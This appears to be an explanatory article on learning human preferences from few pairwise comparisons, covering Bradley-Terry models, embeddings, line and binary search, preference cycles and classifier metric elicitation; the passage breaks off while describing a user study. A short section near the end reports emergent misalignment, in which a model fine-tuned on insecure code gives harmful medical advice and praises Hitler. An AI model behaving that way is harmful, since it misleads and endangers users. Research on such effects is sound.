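# Learning human preferences through one-dimensional comparisons in low-dimensional representations

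## Pairwise comparisons, embeddings and search along a line

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. It is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. For example, a patient in a powered exoskeleton can feel which of two gaits is more comfortable, but hardly anyone could name the right step length in centimetres. People have the same difficulty specifying the tone of a chatbot's answers or the face an image generator should draw. They therefore answer questions about examples, and an algorithm uses the answers to estimate which behaviour they would like best.

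Answering comparisons takes people's time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 700 answers to teach a simulated robot one task and 5,500 for an Atari game, with a neural network learning from scratch what the answers had in common. One way to need far fewer answers is to describe each behaviour by a handful of numbers, draw a line through the space of those numbers, and ask the person to choose between points on the line. About ten answers are then enough if some fairly strict conditions hold.

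### Why people compare and do not score

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two options and says which is better. This avoids a problem with asking people to rate each option on a scale, such as 1 to 5. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), even after careful training, one participant's scale can differ substantially from another's, and a single participant's scale can shift from one day to the next.

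Asking people to compare two items can give more accurate comparisons than asking for scores and sorting them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Half the task sheets asked for numbers, such as the distance between two cities or the age of a person in a photograph, and half asked which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the numeric answers into comparisons and counted mistakes or, in the two tasks with no correct answer, disagreements between workers. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven experiments. The error was 17% against 46% for city distances and 29% against 31% for product taglines, the closest case. Comparing was also faster in every task. A score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values while a comparison yields one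 bit, and anyone who has the scores can sort them to get the comparisons. Asking for comparisons directly would therefore never be more accurate if people compared by scoring each item in their heads and subtracting, but evidently they do not.

More recently, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 2026) had the same experts rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among judges and equals 1 when they all produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers. Comparisons ranked the paintings but did not show how good they were in absolute terms, so the researchers used ratings on which the experts agreed to fix the scale.

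Shah and colleagues showed that the error from scores and the error from comparisons shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, so comparisons are the better choice only if they are sufficiently less noisy to make up for carrying less information. They advise first measuring the noise of both on a few items with known answers. Scores are also easier to collect in bulk, and *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) identifies settings in which a mixture of the two works better than either alone for the same budget. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, suggest using a few cheap scores to find the promising candidates, then comparisons to separate the close ones. Most questions in a search along a line are about close candidates, which favours comparisons.

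### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs a rule that links them to something it can estimate. That something is utility, an unobserved number that a person's choices supposedly follow, higher for better-liked options. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

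When the two utilities are equal, A's chance is 0.5. If u(A) exceeds u(B) by 1, the chance is 0.73. It rises to 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.95 for a difference of 3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula from one in which A's chance is exp(u(A)) divided by the sum of exp(u(A)) and exp(u(B)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(u(A)) gives the version above. Fitting the model means choosing the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. Only differences in utility enter the formula, so adding 100 to every utility changes no prediction, and the comparisons can't determine the absolute level.

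*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions under which the formula holds. Each option has a fixed utility. Each judge adds a personal bias to each utility and always picks the option with the larger total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution (a Gaussian one gives the older Thurstone model, whose curve is much the same). The randomness therefore comes from which judge answers, and a single judge would always repeat the same answer. Other derivations give the same formula but put the randomness inside the person, in which case asking the same person twice can help.

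The plain model also predicts that the chance of a mistake falls to zero when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps the chance of a correct answer at 0.95 however large the difference.

### Turning behaviour into a few numbers

Estimating a separate utility for every option takes many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a lower bound on the order of N log N comparisons for N options, and a public chatbot ranking that used 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. The approach fails for a language model's answers because each answer typically appears in only one comparison. It also can't estimate the utility of an option that nobody has compared yet.

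The remedy is to make utility depend on a description of the option. An embedding is a mapping that turns a behaviour, text or image into a list of numbers, here called z. The simplest assumption is that utility is a weighted sum of those numbers, u = w · z, where the vector w holds the person's weights. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two options' values of z (*Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, Stanford course slides). Only the weights are unknown, so if z has three numbers, there are three weights to learn, regardless of the number of options.

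Neural network embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, which is still too many. Principal component analysis is the standard way to reduce them. It takes the embeddings of a large sample of behaviours, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which the points spread out most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Suppose two measurements of a gait each have variance 5 and their covariance is 3. The variance is 8 along the diagonal on which both rise together and 2 at right angles to it, so the position along the diagonal alone keeps 80% of the variation.

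Principal component analysis uses no information about anyone's preferences. If the letters in a sample differ mostly in length, the first component will be roughly length, and searching along it won't help a reader who cares only about politeness. The first component also depends on the units of measurement. Recording step length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million, which can make the first component mostly step length.

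A learned representation is an embedding fitted to data, such as principal components or the latent space of a generative model, which is the space of numbers from which the model produces its outputs. A specified representation is a short numerical summary that the designer chose, such as the error rates of a classifier or the step length and step duration of a gait. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli described control policies by weights on features that the designer had defined. Christiano and colleagues worked without hand-made features and needed more comparisons as a result.

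A specified summary has named coordinates, so a person can check what the search is varying, but it can represent only what the designer thought of. A learned summary may pick up qualities that nobody listed, but its coordinates often have no names, and a point halfway between two good outputs may not correspond to a good output.

### Finding a peak on a line

When behaviours are represented as points in a space, each point on a line through that space is a starting point plus a multiple t of some direction. Line search finds the best point on the line. The starting point and direction stay fixed, so the only unknown is t.

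If utility along the line rises to a single peak and then falls, golden-section search can narrow down the peak's location using only comparisons. With position t running from 0 to 1, the person first compares the options at 0.382 and 0.618. If they prefer the one at 0.382, the peak cannot lie above 0.618, because utility would then have been rising all the way from 0.382 to 0.618. The search therefore discards everything above 0.618. The option at 0.382 is now 61.8% of the way along the remaining interval, which is one of the two positions to compare next, so the next question needs only one new option, at 0.236. Each answer reduces the interval to 61.8% of its previous length.

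*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) gives a compact proof of this shrinkage and uses the method to tune one setting of an image generator. The comparisons there are based on image-quality scores computed by a program, not on human judgments. However, the search uses only which of two scores is better, so a person's choice can replace the scores.

Golden-section search compares two options about a quarter of the interval apart. Placing them just either side of the middle would let each error-free answer discard nearly half the interval, so seven answers would narrow it about as much as ten do with golden-section search. But the two options would be almost identical, and Wilson and colleagues warn that judging between similar behaviours is difficult and prone to error.

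The method needs utility to have a single peak along the line. If there are two peaks, the search may settle on the lower one, and the person's answers may not reveal the error. The line must also contain a good option. Suppose a person's utility is −(x − 0.8)² − (y − 0.2)², which is highest at x = 0.8 and y = 0.2. A search that varies x while holding y at 0.7 will find x = 0.8, but utility there is 0.25 below the maximum, however many comparisons the person makes.

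### Finding a trade-off between two goals

Sometimes the unknown is how a person trades off one quality against another. Suppose they want more of both z₁ and z₂, such as a system's accuracy and speed, and their utility is linear in the two. Only the ratio of the weights affects which option is best, so we can write utility as u = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ, where the angle θ, between 0 and 90 degrees, describes the person's trade-off.

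Binary search can find the angle θ. The first question offers a choice between one extra unit of z₁ and one extra unit of z₂. If the person chooses z₁, cos θ is greater than sin θ, so θ is below 45 degrees. The next question offers 0.414 units of z₁ (the tangent of 22.5 degrees) against one unit of z₂, and the answer shows whether θ is above or below 22.5 degrees. Each answer halves the range of possible angles, and seven answers bring it below one degree. More generally, the number of comparisons needed to reach a stated accuracy ε, called the query complexity, grows only as log(1/ε).

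In real systems, a designer may have only the options on a frontier, where more of one goal means less of the other. If the frontier bulges outward, a linear utility has a single peak along it, so the angle can be found by searching for that peak. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) applies this kind of binary search to classifiers, and notes that any method limited to comparisons needs at least order log(1/ε) of them in the worst case. Halving the range in this search may take more than one comparison. In the interface described in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), people answered up to three comparisons per round, and the search stopped once the interval was no wider than 0.05.

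Assuming a linear utility is restrictive because its best point along a line segment is always at an end. Someone who dislikes both curt and rambling answers prefers a length in between, so their utility is not linear in length, and they have no fixed exchange rate between length and anything else. Golden-section search over length could still find the length they prefer.

### Ten answers, with and without mistakes

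Ten error-free comparisons on the interval from 0 to 1 narrow the search to a stretch of length 0.618¹⁰, or about 0.008, so they locate the peak to within 0.01. The person sees eleven options, while a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has about a hundred points. In five dimensions that grid has about ten billion points, so methods for many dimensions search one line at a time instead of covering the space.

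People make mistakes, and the search as described never revisits an earlier step. If each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the probability of a correct step to 0.942 and of ten correct steps to 0.55, but requires fifty answers. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of short video clips, so fifty such comparisons would take up to about four minutes. Comparing gaits would take much longer, because someone has to walk in them.

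The figure of 0.55 assumes that five answers to one question are independent. A person who remembers the previous answer will repeat it. Under Sun and colleagues' assumptions, one judge asked five times gives the same answer each time, so taking the majority is no more accurate than asking once. Asking five different judges would help, but the search would then find the group's peak rather than any one person's.

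However, the figure of 0.11 understates the chance of success. When the peak lies between the two options, either answer keeps it inside the interval. The error rate also isn't constant, because mistakes become more likely as the options get closer, when they matter less. Suppose utility is −20(t − 0.3)² and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The person picks the better of the first pair 87% of the time. If the search stays on course, the options in the tenth pair are so close that the person chooses almost at random, but by then a wrong answer moves the estimate by only about 0.01. Missing the peak by 0.05 would lower this person's utility by 0.05, and they would choose the true peak over that estimate only 51% of the time.

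Dufour and colleagues met the same limit with their noisy image scores. Near the optimum, noise decided which half the search kept. The settings it returned in 250 runs had a standard deviation of 0.045, although the tolerance was 0.01. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the networks. Early mistakes do the most harm, so repeating questions helps most at the start.

### Measuring success

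Regret is the utility lost by using the option the method chose instead of the best one available. Cosine alignment is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true preference vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0.985 when they are ten degrees apart. Held-out accuracy is the share of a person's unseen comparisons that the fitted model predicts correctly.

Calculating regret and cosine alignment requires the true utility, which can't be observed directly in a person. Experiments therefore often use a simulated user, a program that answers comparisons from a known utility function. Wilson and colleagues tested their method entirely this way. Measuring held-out accuracy requires only more answers from real people, though this measure has its own weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues used both human and simulated answers in their experiments with simulated robots. Depending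 on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. On one task, people did better than the program, apparently because they had been instructed to favour a robot that stayed upright.

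## One axis of a text embedding, and what more axes add

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) tested whether a single direction in a text embedding could rank everyday situations by how pleasant they are. They used text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns a text into 1,536 numbers, and kept only the first principal component. A text's position along that axis identified the more pleasant of two situations 73.7% of the time. BERT-large, an older language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the task's full training set, scored 74.6%. The embedding is a learned representation, and nobody designed any of its 1,536 numbers to measure pleasantness.

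### The pleasantness test

The test is the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples of moral judgement introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked online workers to write two situations and rank them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it, judging from the standpoint of a typical person in the United States. Other workers ranked the same situations, and the researchers removed those that caused substantial disagreement. In one of the remaining pairs, someone buys a new toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums. In another, someone learns that they have cancer either on their birthday or on their wedding day, and the birthday ranks as more pleasant.

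About 23,000 pairs remain, of which 4,808 form the ordinary test set. Guessing would score 50%. On a test set of this size, a score near 74% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the 0.9-point gap between the single axis and BERT-large could easily be due to chance.

Throwing out the comparisons people disagree on leaves those that most people answer alike, so the test measures whether a model can predict a shared judgement. It can't show whether the same axis would predict what a particular person likes.

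### How the axis was found

Freire's team first computed the embedding of every situation in the training set and rescaled each coordinate to mean zero and variance one. They then ran principal component analysis both on the embeddings of individual situations (single mode) and on differences between two embeddings (paired mode). In paired mode, the two embeddings were of the two situations in a pair or, for prompts that put both situations in a single text, of that text with the situations in each order.

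Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to the labelled training pairs. The labels did not affect the direction of the axis, and with only one component, the regression determines little more than which end is the pleasant one. That takes very few labelled comparisons. If the axis orders 73.7% of pairs correctly, a majority vote over eleven of them would choose the right end with probability 0.96.

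However, the choice of texts was itself a form of supervision, as the researchers acknowledged. Hendrycks's workers wrote every pair to differ in pleasantness, often using mostly the same words in both texts. Subtracting one embedding from the other removes much of what the texts share and leaves what makes one less pleasant. The first component of a random sample of web pages would more likely have reflected their topic or language.

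The headline figure also came from the best of many settings. Freire and colleagues tried fourteen models and seven prompts, such as asking how pleasant the scenario was, and a prompt that improved one model's results could worsen another's. Someone with no labelled comparisons would not have known which combination to use.

### More components and larger models

The 2023 results suggested that accuracy levelled off with 10 to 50 components and that using 100 or more didn't help. Larger models weren't always more accurate. With ten components, accuracy rose and then fell as Microsoft's DeBERTa models got larger.

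Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) revised parts of this in the technical report that followed, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*. They obtained 73.9% from ada-002's first component in single mode, with the situation alone as input. In 2023, the best single-mode score was 68.4%, and the researchers took the higher paired-mode score as confirmation that comparing is easier than judging in isolation. In the later report, the advantage of paired mode was small and they had low confidence in it.

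The best score in the 2024 report was 81.84%, with 300 components. One axis therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement over guessing, which scores 50%. To get the rest, the regression had to fit 300 weights from about 14,000 labelled pairs, whereas with one component it had to fit little more than the sign of a single weight.

With 300 components, accuracy within a model family never fell as the models grew, but with one component it sometimes did, as with DeBERTa. This may be because pleasantness accounts for less of the variance in a larger model's embeddings, so only a later component captures it.

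The comparison with BERT-large soon became outdated. Freire and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which GPT-4 reached 88% with advanced prompting alone, without embeddings or fine-tuning. Their own result still shows that a general-purpose text embedding can contain something close to a utility function for a simple judgement.

### Similar meaning and similar preference

Many systems assume that if someone likes one text, they will like others with nearby embeddings. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this assumption in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, using 11 datasets from online discussions of subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage. Each test compared a statement that a participant had written with two others that the participant had rated differently. An embedding model was correct if it placed the statement the participant liked more closer to the participant's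 own. Four widely used models were correct between 57.8% and 65.2% of the time.

People who agree often use similar words, so these scores could reflect wording alone. To test this, Blair's team had GPT-4o rewrite participants' statements in two ways. One version kept the opinion but changed the words, and the other kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. On 875 such cases, where guessing would score 50%, the best of the four models fell to 48.3% and the worst to 6.3%. All-mpnet-base-v2, which FAR AI had also tested, dropped from 57.8% to 8.2%, which means it almost always placed the opposite opinion closer to the original statement.

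The pairs in ETHICS also share much of their wording, yet a single axis could order most of them. Projecting two texts onto a fixed axis and subtracting cancels whatever they share. But a similarity score compares each text with a third one, and every word it shares with that text makes the two look closer. An embedding can therefore contain a good preference axis even when its distances are misleading.

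Blair and colleagues found further evidence that the embedding contains this information. They left the best embedding model unchanged and used participants' votes on each topic to fit a linear map from its output to 20 numbers. Accuracy rose to 77.6% on the real votes and 81.1% on the rewritten statements. It increased as they added dimensions, starting from one, and levelled off at 20. The map needed only about 50 labelled comparisons on a topic to outperform an embedding model that they had fine-tuned on synthetic examples, which scored 68.6% on real votes.

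In the paper's model, a person's utility for a statement is minus the squared distance between that statement and the person's own statement, after both are mapped. Utility of this form has a single peak along every line, which golden-section search requires. But the votes only weakly support this form, because a version that replaced distance with an inner product did equally well on real votes, at 77.9%, and was worse only on the rewritten statements. No participant voted on those statements, and their labels were inferred from GPT-4o's instructions.

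### A cycle that no score can fit

Extra axes have so far improved accuracy, but they can also separate options on which a group's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose three readers rank three replies from a chatbot. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Each reader is consistent, but their pooled preferences form a cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 2/3 requires a utility difference of log 2, or about 0.69. Reply A would have to be 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. That would put A 2.08 above itself, which is impossible. The best-fitting single score gives all three replies the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair.

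Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, studied scores that depend on an embedding, as they usually do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers fit a score to many people's comparisons and then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. They measured the excess loss, which is how much worse the fitted score predicts choices than the true pooled probabilities do.

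Let p be the true probability that people prefer one reply to another, and let q be the probability that the score implies. The embedding may give several replies identical numbers, in which case the score must treat them as one. Let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding can't tell apart. Dong and colleagues showed that the excess loss splits exactly into two terms:

excess loss = average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, q)

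Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second probability predicts events that occur with the first. It is zero when the two are equal. The first term, the embedding loss, comes from merging replies that people distinguish. The second term, the agreement cost, comes from any inconsistency that remains after merging.

In the example, an embedding that separates all three replies has no embedding loss. The true probability is 2/3 for each pair and the best prediction is 1/2, so the agreement cost is 0.057 (using natural logarithms). If the embedding instead gives A and C the same numbers, their preferences against B are averaged. People prefer A to B with probability 2/3 and C to B with probability 1/3, so the average is 1/2. The cycle disappears and a constant score fits perfectly, but the embedding has discarded real preferences.

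| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates A, B and C | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Treats A and C as identical | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |

### Whether an intermediate dimension is best

Dong and colleagues proved that adding dimensions never increases the average squared gap between p and p̃, provided the larger embedding keeps every distinction the smaller one made. They also derived a lower limit on the agreement cost, based on how often three random replies form a cycle and how strong those cycles are. Part of that limit rises with dimension. In experiments with synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

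More dimensions alone can't explain that last finding. In the example above, the total is the same for both embeddings. In general, a score built on a larger embedding can always leave out the additional numbers and reproduce the best score from the smaller one, so if the fit is perfect, the total loss on the same comparisons can't rise as dimensions are added. A minimum at an intermediate number of dimensions must therefore come from something else, such as a fitting procedure that stops short of the best score or a restriction on which scores it may use. The theorem includes a restriction of this kind, which limits how extreme the score's predictions can be and changes with the embedding.

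In practice, nobody fits a score perfectly, and fitting one to a limited number of answers also risks overfitting. It is therefore sensible to try several dimensions and compare their held-out accuracy, whatever the cause.

The problem also comes mainly from pooling different people's answers. If one person answers according to the Bradley-Terry model and the embedding separates all the options, both terms can be zero. Fitting a separate utility to each person would remove the cycle among the three readers, but it would not determine which reply to give all of them.

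Developers also cannot count on finding the best balance by training the embedding and the score together. Dong and colleagues analysed a procedure that alternates between refitting both and shifting the sample of replies towards higher-scoring ones. The procedure can settle only where the score is constant and so no longer ranks anything. In ten rounds on synthetic data, the total loss rose.

### Using more than one number per option

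One utility per option cannot represent a cycle, but two numbers per option can. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each option i has coordinates aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log-odds of preferring option i to option j are aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ. If b equals 1 for every option, this reduces to aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The three readers' preferences can be represented by placing A, B and C in that order around a circle of radius 0.89, each 120 degrees from the next. The formula then gives a probability of 2/3 for preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. More pairs of coordinates can represent more complicated patterns.

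On four datasets that Zhang and colleagues constructed to contain cycles, their model predicted every preference correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same dataset, so the result shows that the model can represent cycles but is weaker evidence of how it would perform on new data.

They also used RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives a higher score to the answer labelled better in each pair. With a small language model underneath, the average was 74.9% for Bradley-Terry, 80.3% for two dimensions, 82.3% for six and 81.0% for eight. With a larger one, it was 90.6% for Bradley-Terry and 91.9% for eight dimensions, and most of that gain came from the first two dimensions. Because the pairs are separate, a single score could in principle get all of them right, so the improvement isn't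 evidence that the preferences in RewardBench are cyclic.

The researchers then trained a language model with each kind of preference model. After three rounds, the multi-dimensional version had the higher win rate in all four comparisons, as judged by GPT-4-turbo. But its answers were longer, and after correcting for length it had the lower win rate in all four.

Representing the cycle correctly leaves line search with no best option to find among A, B and C, because a majority prefers some alternative to each of them. Zhang's team instead trained the language model to do well on average against a chosen opponent.

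### Twenty-one reasons for preferring an answer

How many axes are needed to describe people's preferences is partly an empirical question. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, claim that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. They selected 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two language models' answers. GPT-4o proposed reasons for each choice, such as conciseness, and grouped the resulting 4,469 distinct labels into 230 categories. They kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity was the most common, at 48% of comparisons, followed by thoroughness at 39% and accuracy at 29%.

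Of the 4,469 labels, 89% fall into the 21 categories. This percentage isn't a share of variance, as it would be in principal component analysis, and it doesn't measure how well 21 numbers predict anyone's choices. The categories overlap, since most comparisons received two.

Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the categories with 50 people, who each saw 20 comparisons and selected reasons why somebody else had preferred the winning answer. They chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time, so the listed reasons are plausible explanations. But people can recognise a plausible reason after the fact without being able to predict the choice. Language models fitted to one person with a few weights test prediction more directly.

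Unlike principal components, the categories all have names, so a designer could ask someone to compare answers that differ in thoroughness.

### Must values be low-dimensional?

Some people concerned with AI alignment argue that human values must be low-dimensional if an AI system is ever to learn them from behaviour. On this view, the brain passes its goals through a narrow channel, and the inconsistency of human values is a symptom of the compression. The argument relies on Abbeel and Ng's bound for learning from demonstrations when the reward is a weighted sum of k features:

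m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, ε is the shortfall in performance the designer will accept, γ is the discount factor for future rewards, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, a reward with 1,000 features requires about 21 billion demonstrations. A reward with ten features requires about 120 million, roughly 180 times fewer.

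The conclusion is too strong. The bound gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but a learner may need far fewer. It also grows only slightly faster than k, so there is no number of dimensions at which learning suddenly becomes impossible. And it doesn't account for anything the system already knows about how the features matter to people. Blair's team needed about 50 comparisons to find a useful map within an existing embedding. The bound does support the weaker claim that a learner needs fewer examples when there are fewer unknown weights.

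Supporters also point to emergent misalignment, in which training a language model to write insecure code leads it to give harmful medical advice and praise Hitler. One or a few directions inside the model can often control the whole change. Supporters infer that the model represents good and bad in very few dimensions, and that human morality may be low-dimensional too.

A direction inside a model does not fully describe the concept it represents. A language model probably has one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The number has meaning only in combination with everything else the model has learned. Similarly, a goodness direction could be one-dimensional even if specifying the concept of goodness takes a great deal of information. That amount is limited, because an 8-billion-parameter model stored at one byte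 per parameter holds its whole knowledge of the world in eight gigabytes.

This distinction explains why the FAR AI axis could require few labelled comparisons without pleasantness being a simple idea. Eleven would usually be enough to tell which end of the axis was pleasant, but only because OpenAI had already trained the embedding model on a vast amount of text.

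## Choosing between trained models by binary search over their trade-offs

A designer can represent a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, by how often it makes each kind of mistake. This is a specified representation, because no part of it is learned from data. The meaning of its numbers is already clear, whereas finding out what the axes of a text embedding measure takes examples, because nobody designed them. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, by Gaurush Hiranandani and three colleagues, uses this representation to work out how much worse a person considers one kind of mistake than another. The paper calls this problem metric elicitation because the result is a performance metric, a formula that scores classifiers as that person would.

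### From a confusion matrix to an angle

Suppose a program flags patients who may have cancer. Its confusion matrix gives the share of patients who are true positives (TP, ill and flagged), false negatives (ill but missed), true negatives (TN, healthy and cleared) and false positives (healthy but flagged). The share of patients who are ill is fixed, so the true positives determine the false negatives, and the true negatives determine the false positives. TP and TN are therefore enough to describe the whole matrix.

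Only some pairs of TP and TN are achievable. Flagging everyone finds every cancer but clears nobody, and flagging no one does the reverse. A hospital could also mix any two available programs by tossing a weighted coin for each patient to decide which one to use. The mixture's TP and TN are the weighted averages of the two programs' values. The achievable points therefore form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. On the upper edge of this set, finding more cancers always means clearing fewer healthy patients.

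The method assumes the same linear utility as in the trade-off between two goals, now with TP and TN as the goals:

u = TP cos θ + TN sin θ

Here cos θ is the value of catching a cancer instead of missing it, and sin θ is the value of clearing a healthy patient instead of raising a false alarm. Each angle has one best point on the upper edge, provided the edge has no corners or flat stretches. That holds if the patients' probabilities of being ill are spread continuously from 0 to 1, without gaps or clusters at a single value.

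If a patient has probability p of being ill, then for a given angle θ, flagging them is worth p cos θ on average and clearing them is worth (1 − p) sin θ, so the best program flags them when p is at least sin θ / (sin θ + cos θ). Every program on the edge can therefore use the same trained model to estimate p, with only the threshold changed.

### Five halvings

As θ goes from 0 to π/2, the best program moves along the edge from flagging everyone to flagging no one. The person's utility has a single peak along this edge, and each round of the search narrows down its position in three steps:

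1. The algorithm divides the current range of angles into four equal parts, which gives five angles a, c, d, e and b in increasing order, and builds the best program for each.
2. The person compares neighbours: a with c, c with d, d with e, and e with b.
3. If they prefer a to c, or c to d, the algorithm keeps the range from a to d. Otherwise, if they prefer d to e, it keeps the range from c to e. If they prefer e to d, it keeps the range from d to b.

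The search stops when the range is no wider than a chosen tolerance, and returns the midpoint. The starting range is 1.571 radians wide, so five halvings reduce it to 0.049, just under a tolerance of 0.05. Five rounds of four comparisons take 20 answers. The comparison of e with b never affects which half the search keeps, so someone who answers the questions in order needs at most three comparisons per round, or 15 in total. Golden-section search would need eight comparisons.

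For example, half of all cases are positive in the artificial data that Hiranandani's team used in their experiments. Suppose the cases are patients and the positive ones have cancer. A doctor who values finding a cancer three times as much as clearing a healthy patient would have a true angle of 18.4 degrees. Out of 100 patients, the program for 0 degrees finds all 50 cancers and clears nobody. The program for 22.5 degrees finds 46.6 cancers and clears 37.8 healthy patients, and the one for 45 degrees finds 43.1 and clears 43.1. At three points per cancer found and one per healthy patient cleared, the doctor's utilities are 150, 177.6 and 172.5. The doctor prefers the middle program to both others, so the peak must lie below 45 degrees.

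| Round | Range of angles before | Best of the five programs | Comparisons needed | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° to 90° | 22.5° | 2 | 0° to 45° |
| 2 | 0° to 45° | 22.5° | 3 | 11.3° to 33.8° |
| 3 | 11.3° to 33.8° | 16.9° | 2 | 11.3° to 22.5° |
| 4 | 11.3° to 22.5° | 19.7° | 3 | 16.9° to 22.5° |
| 5 | 16.9° to 22.5° | 18.3° | 2 | 16.9° to 19.7° |

After 12 comparisons, the estimate is 18.3 degrees, which corresponds to valuing each cancer found 3.03 times as much as each healthy patient cleared. But by the last round, the doctor has to choose between a program that finds 47.2 cancers and clears 36.1 patients and another that finds 47.0 and clears 36.7. If clearing one healthy patient is worth 1 point, the better program is worth only 0.02 points more, so a real doctor could hardly tell them apart.

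### How exact the answer can be

The paper's guarantee allows for this difficulty. It assumes that the person answers correctly whenever two utilities differ by at least δ, and may give any answer when they are closer. Each estimated weight is then off by at most

√2 ε + (2/k₀) √(2k₁δ)

where ε is the tolerance, and k₀ and k₁ depend on how densely the patients' probabilities are packed around the best threshold. More questions shrink only the first part of this error. The second part contains a square root because utility is nearly flat at its peak. An angle that is wrong by a small amount t costs about t² in utility, so a person who can't notice a loss of δ can't correct an error of about √δ in the angle.

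This model of human error is more lenient than Bradley-Terry, in which people sometimes choose the worse option even when the difference is noticeable.

Hiranandani's team tested the method with simulated users. On artificial data, with a tolerance of 0.02 radians, it recovered eight preferences to within 0.01 on each weight. It was less accurate on two real datasets, one of 19,020 cases and a breast cancer dataset of 569, where the team tried 28 preferences. At a tolerance of 0.05, the search missed the true preference in 14% of trials on the larger dataset and 43% on the smaller one. At 0.11, those rates fell to 0% and 7%. A second version of the underlying model did worse on both datasets.

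These failures occurred even though the simulated users made no mistakes. A few hundred test cases yield only a limited number of different confusion matrices, so the search gets stuck at the nearest available one, no matter how many questions the person answers. Adding test cases would help because it would make more matrices available.

The method also works for some non-linear metrics that are ratios of two linear formulas, such as the F1 score. The algorithm searches for the best program on the upper edge and the worst on the lower edge, then solves for the weights without further questions. This roughly doubles the number of comparisons, and the estimated weights can be far from the true ones. In one test on the larger dataset, the true weight on true positives in the numerator was 0.80, but the estimate was 0.23. The estimated formula was still roughly proportional to the true one across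 the programs tested, which suggests that different weights can rank the available programs in nearly the same order.

### Ten people and a cancer test

Tests with simulated users don't show whether people can read a confusion matrix. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built a web interface for the method and tried it with ten people. They were 25 to 28 years old and all had degrees. Five knew nothing about machine learning. Five knew nothing about healthcare, two had some knowledge of it, and three didn't answer the healthcare question.

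The researchers trained a model on half of a 699-sample breast cancer dataset and used the other half to compute confusion matrices for thresholds between 0 and 1. Each question offered a choice between two matrices shown side by side. Each matrix appeared as both a flow chart and a bar chart, with the numbers converted to patients out of 100.

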